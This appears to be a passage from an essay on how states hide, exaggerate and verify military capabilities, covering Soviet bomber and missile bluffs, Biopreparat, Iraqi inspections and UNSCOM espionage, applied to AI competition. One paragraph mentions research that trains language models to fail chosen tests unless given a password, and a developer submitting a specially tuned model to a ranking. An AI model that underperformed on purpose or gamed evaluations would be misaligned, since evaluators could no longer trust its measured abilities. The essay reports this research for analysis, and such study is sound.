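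Honesty would not remove every cause of war. Fearon's second cause is that states can't bind themselves to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this is the greater danger as one state approaches superintelligence.

### Hiding strength

In late November 1950, the American command in Korea believed that over 440,000 United Nations troops faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops. China had sent more than 300,000, who hid by day and had orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared. Slantchev (2010) asked in *Feigning Weakness* why China concealed an army that might have scared the Americans away from its border.

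He thinks a strong state wants its rival to believe it is strong while they bargain and weak if they fight. In his model, one side makes a demand, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Before fighting, the second side can mobilise extra forces, which is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong opponent would win 70% of the time if the second side doesn't mobilise and 40% if it does. For a weak opponent, the figures are 40% and 35%. Suppose also that the second side will mobilise only if doing so cuts its opponent's chance of winning by at least 15 points on average. It will then mobilise once it thinks the opponent is at least 40% likely to be strong. A strong state that keeps its rival's estimate below 40% would win 70% of the time instead of 40%, which can be worth more than a better offer in bargaining. It therefore sometimes makes the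 same modest demand a weak state would.

If a state had a model that could break into its rival's networks, announcing it would prompt the rival to secure them. The rival therefore should not take silence as evidence that no such model exists. Slantchev also suspects that democracies do worse in such crises because they find it hard to hide their resolve.

### Hiding weakness

A weak state may prefer that nobody knows its capabilities. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that can secretly try to build advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. Some types of big power attack only if they think the small power is unarmed.

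Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack costs the small power 100 units, or 50 if it has the weapons, and that a weapons programme costs 20. If inspectors report the truth, the chance of attack is 40% if it is unarmed and 10% if it is armed. Arming cuts its expected loss from 40 to 5, so it arms. If it refuses inspectors and the chance is 15% either way, arming saves only 7.5, so it doesn't arm. Doubt deters attack enough that it isn't worth building the weapons, and the big power also gains because it faces fewer of them. This is an argument against forcing inspections on every state.

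Doubt about whether the small power is armed deters the big power only if there is a real chance that it is, and the big power will sometimes attack by mistake. A small power that does have weapons may also be afraid to reveal them, because the big power might conclude that it would pass them to terrorists.

For AI, the comparable case is a trailing government that keeps its rival unsure how far behind it is. That government has less need to rush if its rival can't rule out that it has something dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a less reassuring model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, in which states keep their capabilities private to improve their bargaining position, even when this makes war more likely.

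### Which secrets to show

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, studied military technologies that stop working once the enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States took years to recover some of the ability. Green and Long proposed that a state deciding what to reveal should consider whether it could replace the capability and how easily its rival could counter it.

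In the early 1980s, the United States allegedly developed CANOPY WING, a programme to disrupt Soviet command systems, and kept it hidden because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Washington published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to expose Moscow's lies about the attack. Publishing it carried less risk because the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, found that states in long peacetime rivalries likewise tend to hide capabilities that a rival could easily counter and reveal those that are replaceable or hard to counter quickly.

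A state can also reveal a capability without revealing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical data. He adds that a show of strength attracts allies, since countries tend to side with likely winners, but that appearances can mislead them. Soviet warships carried their missiles on deck and looked formidable, while the better American ships kept theirs out of sight. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests revealing a capability so that the rival spends money defending against something it only partly understands.

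By the two tests, a government should hide a software flaw that its model has found, because the rival can quickly fix it. It loses much less by announcing that its models write excellent code. The rival has no quick countermeasure to general coding ability, the announcement may impress foreign customers and investors, and outsiders will find out anyway when the product goes on sale.

### The Soviet bombers and missiles

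At a Moscow air show in July 1955, ten of the new Soviet M-4 long-range bombers flew past the foreign guests. According to the usual account, they then turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers counted 28. The deception was worthwhile because a flypast is normally good evidence of how many aircraft a state has. Some American projections rose to as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, but the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 that year.

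In 1956, Congress added over $900 million to the Air Force budget, more than President Eisenhower wanted. Boeing had delivered 744 B-52 bombers by the end of 1962, though the Air Force had already planned a large fleet before the air show. From July 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet bases and found few of the new Soviet bombers, but Eisenhower could not use the photographs in public without revealing the flights.

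Khrushchev then made similar claims about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket that October. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that Moscow could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In November 1959 Khrushchev said that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

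| | Estimate or claim | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, 1960 | Up to 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1961 | Up to 500 (1958 estimate); 50 to 100 launchers (June 1961); 10 to 25 (September 1961) | Four on operational launch pads |

Khrushchev's boasts worked for a time because outsiders could not visit the factory and Sputnik made the claim believable. But he gained little from them. He had demanded in 1958 that Western troops leave West Berlin, and they stayed. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviets could do by striking first. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,054 intercontinental missiles, along with 41 missile submarines. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which many historians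 think was partly an attempt to make up for the Soviet Union's real inferiority.

The bluff explains only part of the American build-up. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and his administration ordered many of the missiles after learning that America was ahead. American estimates had also followed the interests of the services that made them. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence, whose service would operate the new missiles, gave the highest count of Soviet launchers, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. The bluff gave people who already wanted more weapons an argument that their opponents could not disprove without secret photographs.

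### Saddam Hussein's doubt

Iraq had chemical weapons in the 1980s and, according to the American-led Iraq Survey Group, destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. Baliga and Sjöström quote a 2006 study by Kevin Woods and his coauthors, based on captured records, according to which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons left. He rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought this would embolden his enemies to attack.

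Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, might attack if Saddam's Iraq looked weak, and the United States might attack if Iraq looked dangerous. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) shows that a state in this position can rationally stay ambiguous about its strength, depending on how aggressive the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is. Saddam told his FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran than about the Americans, although as a prisoner awaiting trial he had reason to present his choices favorably.

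The policy failed after September 2001, when officials in Washington became much more worried that Iraq would pass weapons to terrorists. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a big power convinced that a small one would do this attacks more readily if it thinks the small one is armed, so the doubt that had protected Iraq now put it at risk. American intelligence agencies estimated in October 2002 that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents. In December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had any such weapons, which was true on the main point. By March 2003 UN inspectors had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles. The invasion began that month, and Baghdad fell in three weeks.

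Iraq had lied to inspectors before, so its denial alone was not credible, and inspecting 411 sites could not prove that it had no weapons of mass destruction. The evidence also fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation that Saddam obstructed inspections to protect himself from a coup or assassination. That motive is compatible with deliberate ambiguity about his weapons, but by late 2002 he was letting inspectors in, so the ambiguity was no longer entirely his choice.

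### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, assuming that its 2.788 million chip-hours were rented at $2 each. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, investors took the figure as proof that powerful AI needed few chips, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025.

Outsiders can partly check the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter (a number the model uses to process a given piece of text) per piece of training text. V3 has about 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that averages about 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per chip, roughly a third of what an H800 can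 do in the usual number format and a normal rate for a well-run site. The check is only partial because anyone can count the parameters in the released weights, but only DeepSeek knows how much text it used.

The figure for the run is plausible, but it excludes the cost of buying the chips and running earlier experiments. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million. Many readers confused the rental cost of one run with the cost of building an AI company, despite a caveat in DeepSeek's own paper that should have prevented the mistake.

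DeepSeek's chip holdings are harder to establish. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20, and that it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of American export controls. In response to later accusations, Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned some older A100 chips.

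Almost everyone in the dispute over DeepSeek's costs and chips had a reason to exaggerate or understate. A low reported cost made DeepSeek's engineers look brilliant and export controls look useless, and the company could hardly have admitted to holding smuggled chips if it had them. A large hidden stock would help the case of Americans who wanted stricter controls. The two main figures are compatible, since a company with 50,000 chips can train one model on 2,048 of them. No outsider has published a count that settles how many chips DeepSeek has, and testing the model couldn't settle it either.

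### Testing a rival's model

Claims about what a model can do are easier to settle. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results for DeepSeek's models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that an American model matched DeepSeek's best at a 35% lower average cost, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. CAISI belongs to his department, so its choice of benchmarks deserves scrutiny, but anyone with enough computers can download the weights and repeat the tests. Outsiders can also check the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models lag.

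Americans with different interests have described the same Chinese models very differently. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind, while arguing that overly strict chip controls would help Chinese suppliers. That November Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and wanted to sell chips to China, told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race. He soon revised this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind". Advocates of controls have cited the same narrow gap to argue for withholding chips. They could all make their case without inventing a Chinese capability, because "behind" can refer to the best model, the number of chips or adoption by industry.

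Developers can also tamper with tests. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to a public ranking, where it came second. The downloadable version came 32nd, and users noticed the difference within days. Understating a model's abilities takes more skill. Researchers have trained models to fail chosen tests unless the user enters a password, but a tester who has the weights can often recover the hidden ability with a little further training. Testers can't do this if the model runs only on its owner's servers.

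### What nobody outside has seen

A developer can have a model for months before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Since 2024, American and British institutes have tested some American models before release, with the developers' permission. Neither Beijing nor Washington has such access to the other country's unreleased models.

The owner of an unreleased model can prove that the model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and published the proofs. Mathematicians could confirm that the proofs were correct, but they couldn't tell how many attempts the model had needed or how much computing power each took. Google's model reached the same score, and the Olympiad's own graders certified its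 answers. A state could demonstrate a capability to a rival in this way, but it couldn't prove that it had nothing better in reserve.

| Claim | If the state overstates | If the state understates |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of a downloadable model | Testers find the shortfall quickly | Testers can often recover what the developer hid |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Rivals can ask for a demonstration | Only a leak, a spy or a later release reveals it |
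| Cost of one training run | Arithmetic gives a rough check if the developer states the amount of training data | The same arithmetic applies |
| Total number of chips | Rivals can look for the buildings and the power supply | Purchase records and satellite images give a minimum, but smuggled chips may escape both |

The Soviet Union overstated its missile capabilities, and photographs eventually exposed the claims. Understating AI capabilities by withholding a model is safer, because the state only has to delay the release and doesn't have to say anything false. Companies also delay releases for commercial and safety reasons. Hiding a model behind a formal declaration is a separate problem.

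A rival should therefore treat a state's best released model as the minimum it can do, and estimate how much further ahead its unreleased models are. Suppose Chinese released models trail American ones by seven months, American developers hold back their best models for six months and Chinese developers for two. The true American lead is then 11 months. If Washington guesses that Chinese developers hold theirs back for eight months, it will think its lead is only five. Beijing could truthfully say the delay is two months, but American officials would expect a government hiding an eight-month delay to say the same.

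## How did the Soviet Union conceal and deceive while bound by arms control?

Khrushchev exaggerated his bomber and missile forces without breaking any agreement, but his successors hid activities and weapons covered by agreements they had signed. They ran a biological weapons programme for almost two decades after renouncing such weapons, built a radar where a treaty forbade it, encrypted signals that American monitors relied on, and kept quiet about missiles in Eastern Europe. The biological programme matters most here because the Soviet Union used a confidence-building measure to help hide it.

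### A promise without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban such weapons, and Washington and Moscow negotiated the final text. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, they removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

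By then Soviet leaders had approved a large expansion of their biological weapons programme. Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of 1971, while Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places it between 1969 and 1971. Soviet leaders wanted to use genetic engineering to make germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, which worked alongside the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Together they had 40 to 50 research and production sites. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, and at least seven plants could start making thousands of tons within a year of an order.

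Biopreparat's institutes had two cover stories, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). Local people heard that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. Some employees heard that it was developing defences against germ weapons. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, that meant 30 of the 4,200 staff. Many others probably guessed, and Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, thought only a child could have missed its purpose.

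Limiting the number of people who know a secret makes it last longer. Suppose each person who knows the whole truth has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting each year. With 30 people, the chance that at least one defects within 16 years is 38%. With 4,200, it is over 98% in the first year. Biopreparat was 16 years old when its first major defector left.

### Sverdlovsk

The programme nearly came to light in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Viktor Romanenko, who worked for the city's epidemiological service, later described the cover-up in the NZ Herald. He knew at once from the pattern and timing of the cases that the source was airborne, but he and his colleagues spent months seizing and testing meat while KGB agents took away medical records.

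American intelligence agencies suspected that a leak from a military laboratory had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak. According to the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, outsiders had little evidence. They didn't know whether 60 people had died or almost 1,000, and Moscow refused to let investigators into the city. The subject was still open on 11 April 1988, when a public meeting at the US National Academy of Sciences discussed the outbreak. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, reported on the meeting to the deputy head of the CIA two days later.

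Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was among the American scientists who doubted the intelligence agencies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to Sverdlovsk. Their paper in *Science*, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. The Soviet claim that the victims had caught anthrax from meat was plausible, because people do catch it that way, and refuting it took evidence of where the victims had lived and worked.

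### The annual forms

In 1986 the parties to the convention agreed to exchange information every year, starting in 1987, about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They hoped this would reduce suspicion, but nobody checked the reports. According to the University of Maryland presentation, the Soviet Union claimed in the forms it submitted under Gorbachev that it had only a defensive programme.

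Leitenberg found from Politburo documents that Soviet leaders knew of the germ weapons programme and had begun discussing it, under the name "Special Problems", in November 1986. Negotiations on chemical weapons were likely to bring foreign inspectors, so the Politburo planned to destroy the germ stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. The destruction apparently didn't begin until late 1989, but the prospect of inspectors had led the Politburo to give up part of its arsenal, which the forms had never done.

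In September 1991 the parties added new forms, set out in an annex to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1992). On Form F, each state was to describe any offensive or defensive programme it had run since 1946. Russia's reply in 1992 was so unsatisfactory that the United States and Britain made it promise that September to clarify its answer. The University of Maryland presentation calls the episode a "débâcle" and adds that Russia had still not given an account that met the form's requirements.

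The forms themselves were also weak. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) recounts that the British government blamed their limited success partly on the lack of any legal obligation to complete them. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, and diplomats told Rissanen that Washington had left this work out of its declarations. Whether or not the projects were lawful, a government that relied on the American forms would have had a false picture of American work.

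### What a defector made possible

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin documents to show how officials prepared for the questions they expected. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with Washington. Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry gave way the next day.

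The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the defence industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum that left out or distorted much of the programme's history. Gorbachev's officials were deceiving him, but he knew that the programme was illegal. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials pressed him or his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. When a senior Biopreparat official, Ken Alibek, brought the draft reply to the protest to the Foreign Ministry, a deputy minister told Alibek he knew none of it was true.

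Gorbachev agreed to let foreigners visit, and in January 1991 an American and British team toured four Biopreparat institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, wrote in the same yearbook as Rissanen that the long negotiations over terms gave the institutes time to clean up and rehearse their stories. At Obolensk, officials kept the team out of the plague laboratories by claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted to smallpox research, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

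Moscow demanded visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team inspected four American sites, three of which had contributed to the programme that Nixon ended. The team saw dilapidated bunkers and derelict filling lines, and claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability.

After the Soviet Union broke up, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, and in April 1992 he banned the work. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists an *Izvestiya* headline that read "We Were Deceived". On 14 September, Russia, the United States and Britain announced an agreement under which Russia would accept visits to any non-military biological site. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted an American official who saw no need to reciprocate because only Russia had to deal with "a 20-year Soviet violation". However, the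 agreement envisaged visits in all three countries.

The next visits, in October 1993 and January 1994, were limited to four Russian sites, and the governments argued about what counted as one site. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. Russia would open those only if the visitors gave up a site elsewhere. Even so, the team saw large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for filling weapons.

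The visits followed *managed access*, meaning inspection under agreed limits that let the host shield anything unrelated to the inspection. Kelly judged that managed access failed because it requires a high level of cooperation. A host with something to hide can use the same limits as an honest host with commercial secrets, and the visitor can't tell the two apart. Russia never opened its military biological sites.

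For its return visits, Russia chose two plants belonging to Pfizer, the American drug company. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it let the Russians in. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer, but the industry's anger contributed to Washington's decision in 2001 to reject a protocol that would have added verification to the convention. The talks with Russia had already ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that Washington never answered.

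Kelly found that the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites but produced no "smoking gun". The visitors depended on intelligence, especially from defectors, to judge what their hosts told them. Alibek, who had helped host the first visits, defected in the autumn of 1992 and confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors.

### What Washington told Moscow

The United States was also deceiving the Soviet Union about chemical and biological weapons. From the mid-1960s, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false research data in an operation called Shocker. Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant whom Soviet officers believed they had recruited, passed them documents about a nerve agent that American chemists had failed to make usable. The Americans hoped that Soviet laboratories would waste money on it. David Wise, the journalist who told Cassidy's story in 2000,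 suggested that the documents might instead have spurred Soviet chemists to develop new agents, though no published Soviet record confirms this.

After Nixon's announcement, the operation also sent the message that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971. The messages had stopped by the middle of that year, shortly before the date Leitenberg gives for the Soviet decision.

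Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the Soviet programme suggested that the false messages "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The claims are compatible if the messages increased anthrax production within a programme that would have gone ahead anyway. The Central Committee papers Leitenberg used don't mention the messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about 1971.

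Zilinskas stresses other causes. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted money for modern biology and found the military willing to provide it. Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the tour was superficial. KGB officers kept telling Soviet scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons. The United States had disclosed the truth and allowed a visit, but it had also spent more than a year secretly contradicting that disclosure.

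Genuine American publications also helped the Soviet biological weapons programme. Theodor Rosebury, who had led wartime research on airborne infection, published an article in 1947 and a book in 1949. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these works were the main reason Moscow strengthened its programme in the 1950s. The Pentagon later released designs for small germ bombs, which Soviet engineers apparently copied. Like the Smyth Report, these publications showed Soviet scientists which direction to take.

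### A radar in the wrong place

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Large radars take years to build, and a country that already had them could add interceptors fairly quickly. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Around 1980 the Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across its own territory. American satellites photographed it in 1983.

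Moscow claimed that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The radar's direction and its resemblance to known early-warning radars suggested otherwise, but photographs couldn't prove its intended use. In September 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen tour the unfinished building. They found the workmanship poor and doubted that the radar could direct a missile defence, as the Reagan administration feared it could. On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar openly violated the treaty and that the leadership had needed years to establish the truth. The Soviet Union then dismantled it.

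Former Soviet officials have said the site was chosen mainly to avoid the cost of building in the far north. If they are right, Washington was correct about the violation but overestimated the strategic intent behind it.

### Signals the Americans could no longer read

During a test flight, a missile sends its engineers *telemetry*, radio signals that report its speed, fuel and other measurements. American analysts intercepted Soviet telemetry and used it to estimate a missile's size and how many warheads it could carry. The 1972 SALT I agreement barred deliberate concealment that impeded verification by satellites and other remote means. SALT II, signed in June 1979, applied this rule to telemetry, which could be encrypted unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty.

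The Soviet Union began encrypting some of its telemetry in the 1970s. By the early 1980s, according to American officials, it was encrypting nearly all the signals from tests of its SS-25 missile. When Washington protested, Moscow asked which signals the Americans needed. They refused to say, because the answer would have revealed what their antennas could pick up and what their analysts could deduce from it. Here the transparency-security tradeoff constrained the verifier rather than the state being verified.

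American monitors could see at once that the Soviets were encrypting telemetry from their missile tests, but they couldn't prove that the missing data mattered for compliance. The United States also weakened its complaint by never ratifying SALT II. The 1991 START treaty resolved the dispute by banning encryption of telemetry, with a few exceptions, and requiring each side to give the other recordings of its test flights, without either having to reveal which parts of the data it needed.

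### The missing SS-23s

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, required the two superpowers to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union declared and destroyed more than 200 SS-23 missiles but did not mention that it had supplied others to its allies. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had 24, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also turned out to have some.

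Moscow argued that it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty, which bound only the two superpowers. Washington accused it of negotiating in bad faith. Even if Moscow was legally right, the omission mattered because American negotiators had believed that the treaty would remove these missiles from Europe. The treaty's inspectors had unusually wide access for their time, but they visited sites that the parties had declared. The missiles came to light only after the communist government that had accepted them fell.

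| Case | First evidence outside the Soviet bloc | What settled the question |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Suspicions after the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak | Defectors from 1989, visits from 1991, Yeltsin's admission in 1992 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite photographs in 1983 | Shevardnadze's admission in 1989 |
| Telemetry | The encrypted signals themselves | Nothing; START changed the rules in 1991 |
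| SS-23 missiles | East Germany's disclosure in 1990 | The same disclosure |

In none of these cases did a routine treaty inspection discover what the Soviet Union was hiding.

### Was there a grand deception?

Some Americans thought these cases were parts of a single strategy. According to Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed the SALT agreements, claimed that Moscow was using arms control to "lull" the West while gaining nuclear superiority. Trachtenberg (2025) takes a similar view in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He thinks Soviet cheating showed that the two sides never shared the same goals, and he expects agreements with Russia and China to fail for the same reason. He mentions the violations only in general terms, so his essay doesn't show that anyone coordinated them.

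Soviet records show deliberate lying, but a few officials could do it without a master plan. On biological weapons, the Foreign Ministry wanted to disclose a little more and the Defence Ministry stopped it. Military officials also lied to the Politburo. Other deceptions were more centralised. For decades the Soviet Union accused the United States of germ warfare, first in 1949 and most famously during the Korean War. According to the University of Maryland presentation, Central Committee documents from 1953 describe the Korean charges as fraudulent. In the 1980s Soviet propaganda blamed the United States for AIDS.

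Americans who expected Soviet deception sometimes believed in weapons that didn't exist. In 1981 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using "yellow rain", a fungal poison, in Southeast Asia. Investigators eventually found the charge unsubstantiated. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a Soviet intercontinental missile with a germ warhead.

Soviet deception had encouraged some of the overestimates. Zilinskas writes that Moscow exaggerated its strength in the 1970s, and that this made American officials very worried about Soviet chemical weapons. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, expected the Soviet Union to use them even if NATO didn't. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet military planner, later described them as a secondary weapon, meant only for retaliation.

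False accusations also made true ones harder to believe. Meselson had helped discredit the yellow rain charges, and the National Security Archive thinks this probably made him more doubtful when the same agencies blamed a military laboratory for the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Biopreparat's cover was convincing because its institutes did some real civilian work. An AI computing site has an even better cover, because visitors who saw its chips running a chatbot would learn nothing about what the chips had done the month before.

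Yazov's objection to openness would also apply to regular declarations about AI. Once a government has filed a false report, an honest one would reveal the lie, and each further false report would give it more to admit. But how much it would have to admit depends on the rules. Soviet germ weapons broke a treaty, but no treaty forbids training a large model, so a government that had only promised to report its training runs could correct an omission with much less embarrassment.

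The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret for so long largely because its society was closed. The KGB could confiscate medical records and silence witnesses in a city of over a million people. By contrast, a newspaper reported on American biodefence projects. Employees of American AI companies change jobs, talk to journalists and sometimes resign in public. Chinese AI developers publish far more than Biopreparat did, but their government controls the press and could suppress reports of an accident.

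Other lessons depend on physical evidence. Satellites could photograph the radar, and the anthrax left a line of deaths downwind. A model trained in secret leaves no such evidence unless someone uses it outside the laboratory, so rivals would depend even more on insiders. But an insider in an AI laboratory could offer better proof than Pasechnik, who could only describe what his institute had done. An engineer who copied the training records could show exactly when a run took place and how large it was.

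## Have inspections and exchanges been used for spying?

The Soviet cases involved deception by the hosts, but visitors can be deceptive too. Iraq complained for years that the United Nations weapons inspectors on its territory were working for American intelligence. In January 1999 American officials confirmed part of the complaint.

### Two eavesdropping operations in Iraq

The inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, which the Security Council had set up in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, ran it until 1997, and Richard Butler, an Australian, succeeded him. UNSCOM started without even a map of Iraq. The United States supplied maps, experts, technical equipment and photographs from U-2 spy planes.

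The first eavesdropping operation was the inspectors' idea. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US marine, suggested to Israeli intelligence that it supply his colleagues with commercial radio scanners. Ekeus approved, and from 1996 inspectors carried scanners and recorders into Iraq. They picked up the coded traffic of the units that guarded Saddam Hussein, including warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. The recordings had to go to Britain, Israel or the United States for decoding, so the inspectors never heard a warning in time to act on it, but they learned how Iraq hid things. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reposts the Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 that explained the system.

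In March 1998 the United States took over the interception. It installed automatic equipment that monitored the frequencies the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted and sent the traffic by satellite to the agency's headquarters. Washington decided what was relevant, gave that to UNSCOM and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise the regime. UNSCOM had no way to check the selection. The NSA supplied partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. At one point UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans let them visit the NSA to see the raw material. The problem began before the takeover. In a Washington Post article of 6 January, Gellman (1999) quoted a 1996 memo in which Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had run three collection missions and seen none of the data.

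*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials called the extra intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' work. They had a point, because Saddam's guards also hid the weapons work and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so nobody could listen to one without hearing the other. Ekeus had told Security Council members about this in early 1997. But an adviser to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told Gellman that the UN could not be party to an operation to overthrow one of its members.

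The second operation had no such justification. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites, many with video cameras, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. In a second article, published on 2 March, Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside. Some stations stood near junctions of the Iraqi army's microwave network, whose narrow beams are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. The antennas collected routine messages between commanders and their infantry and armoured units. An inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in when an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

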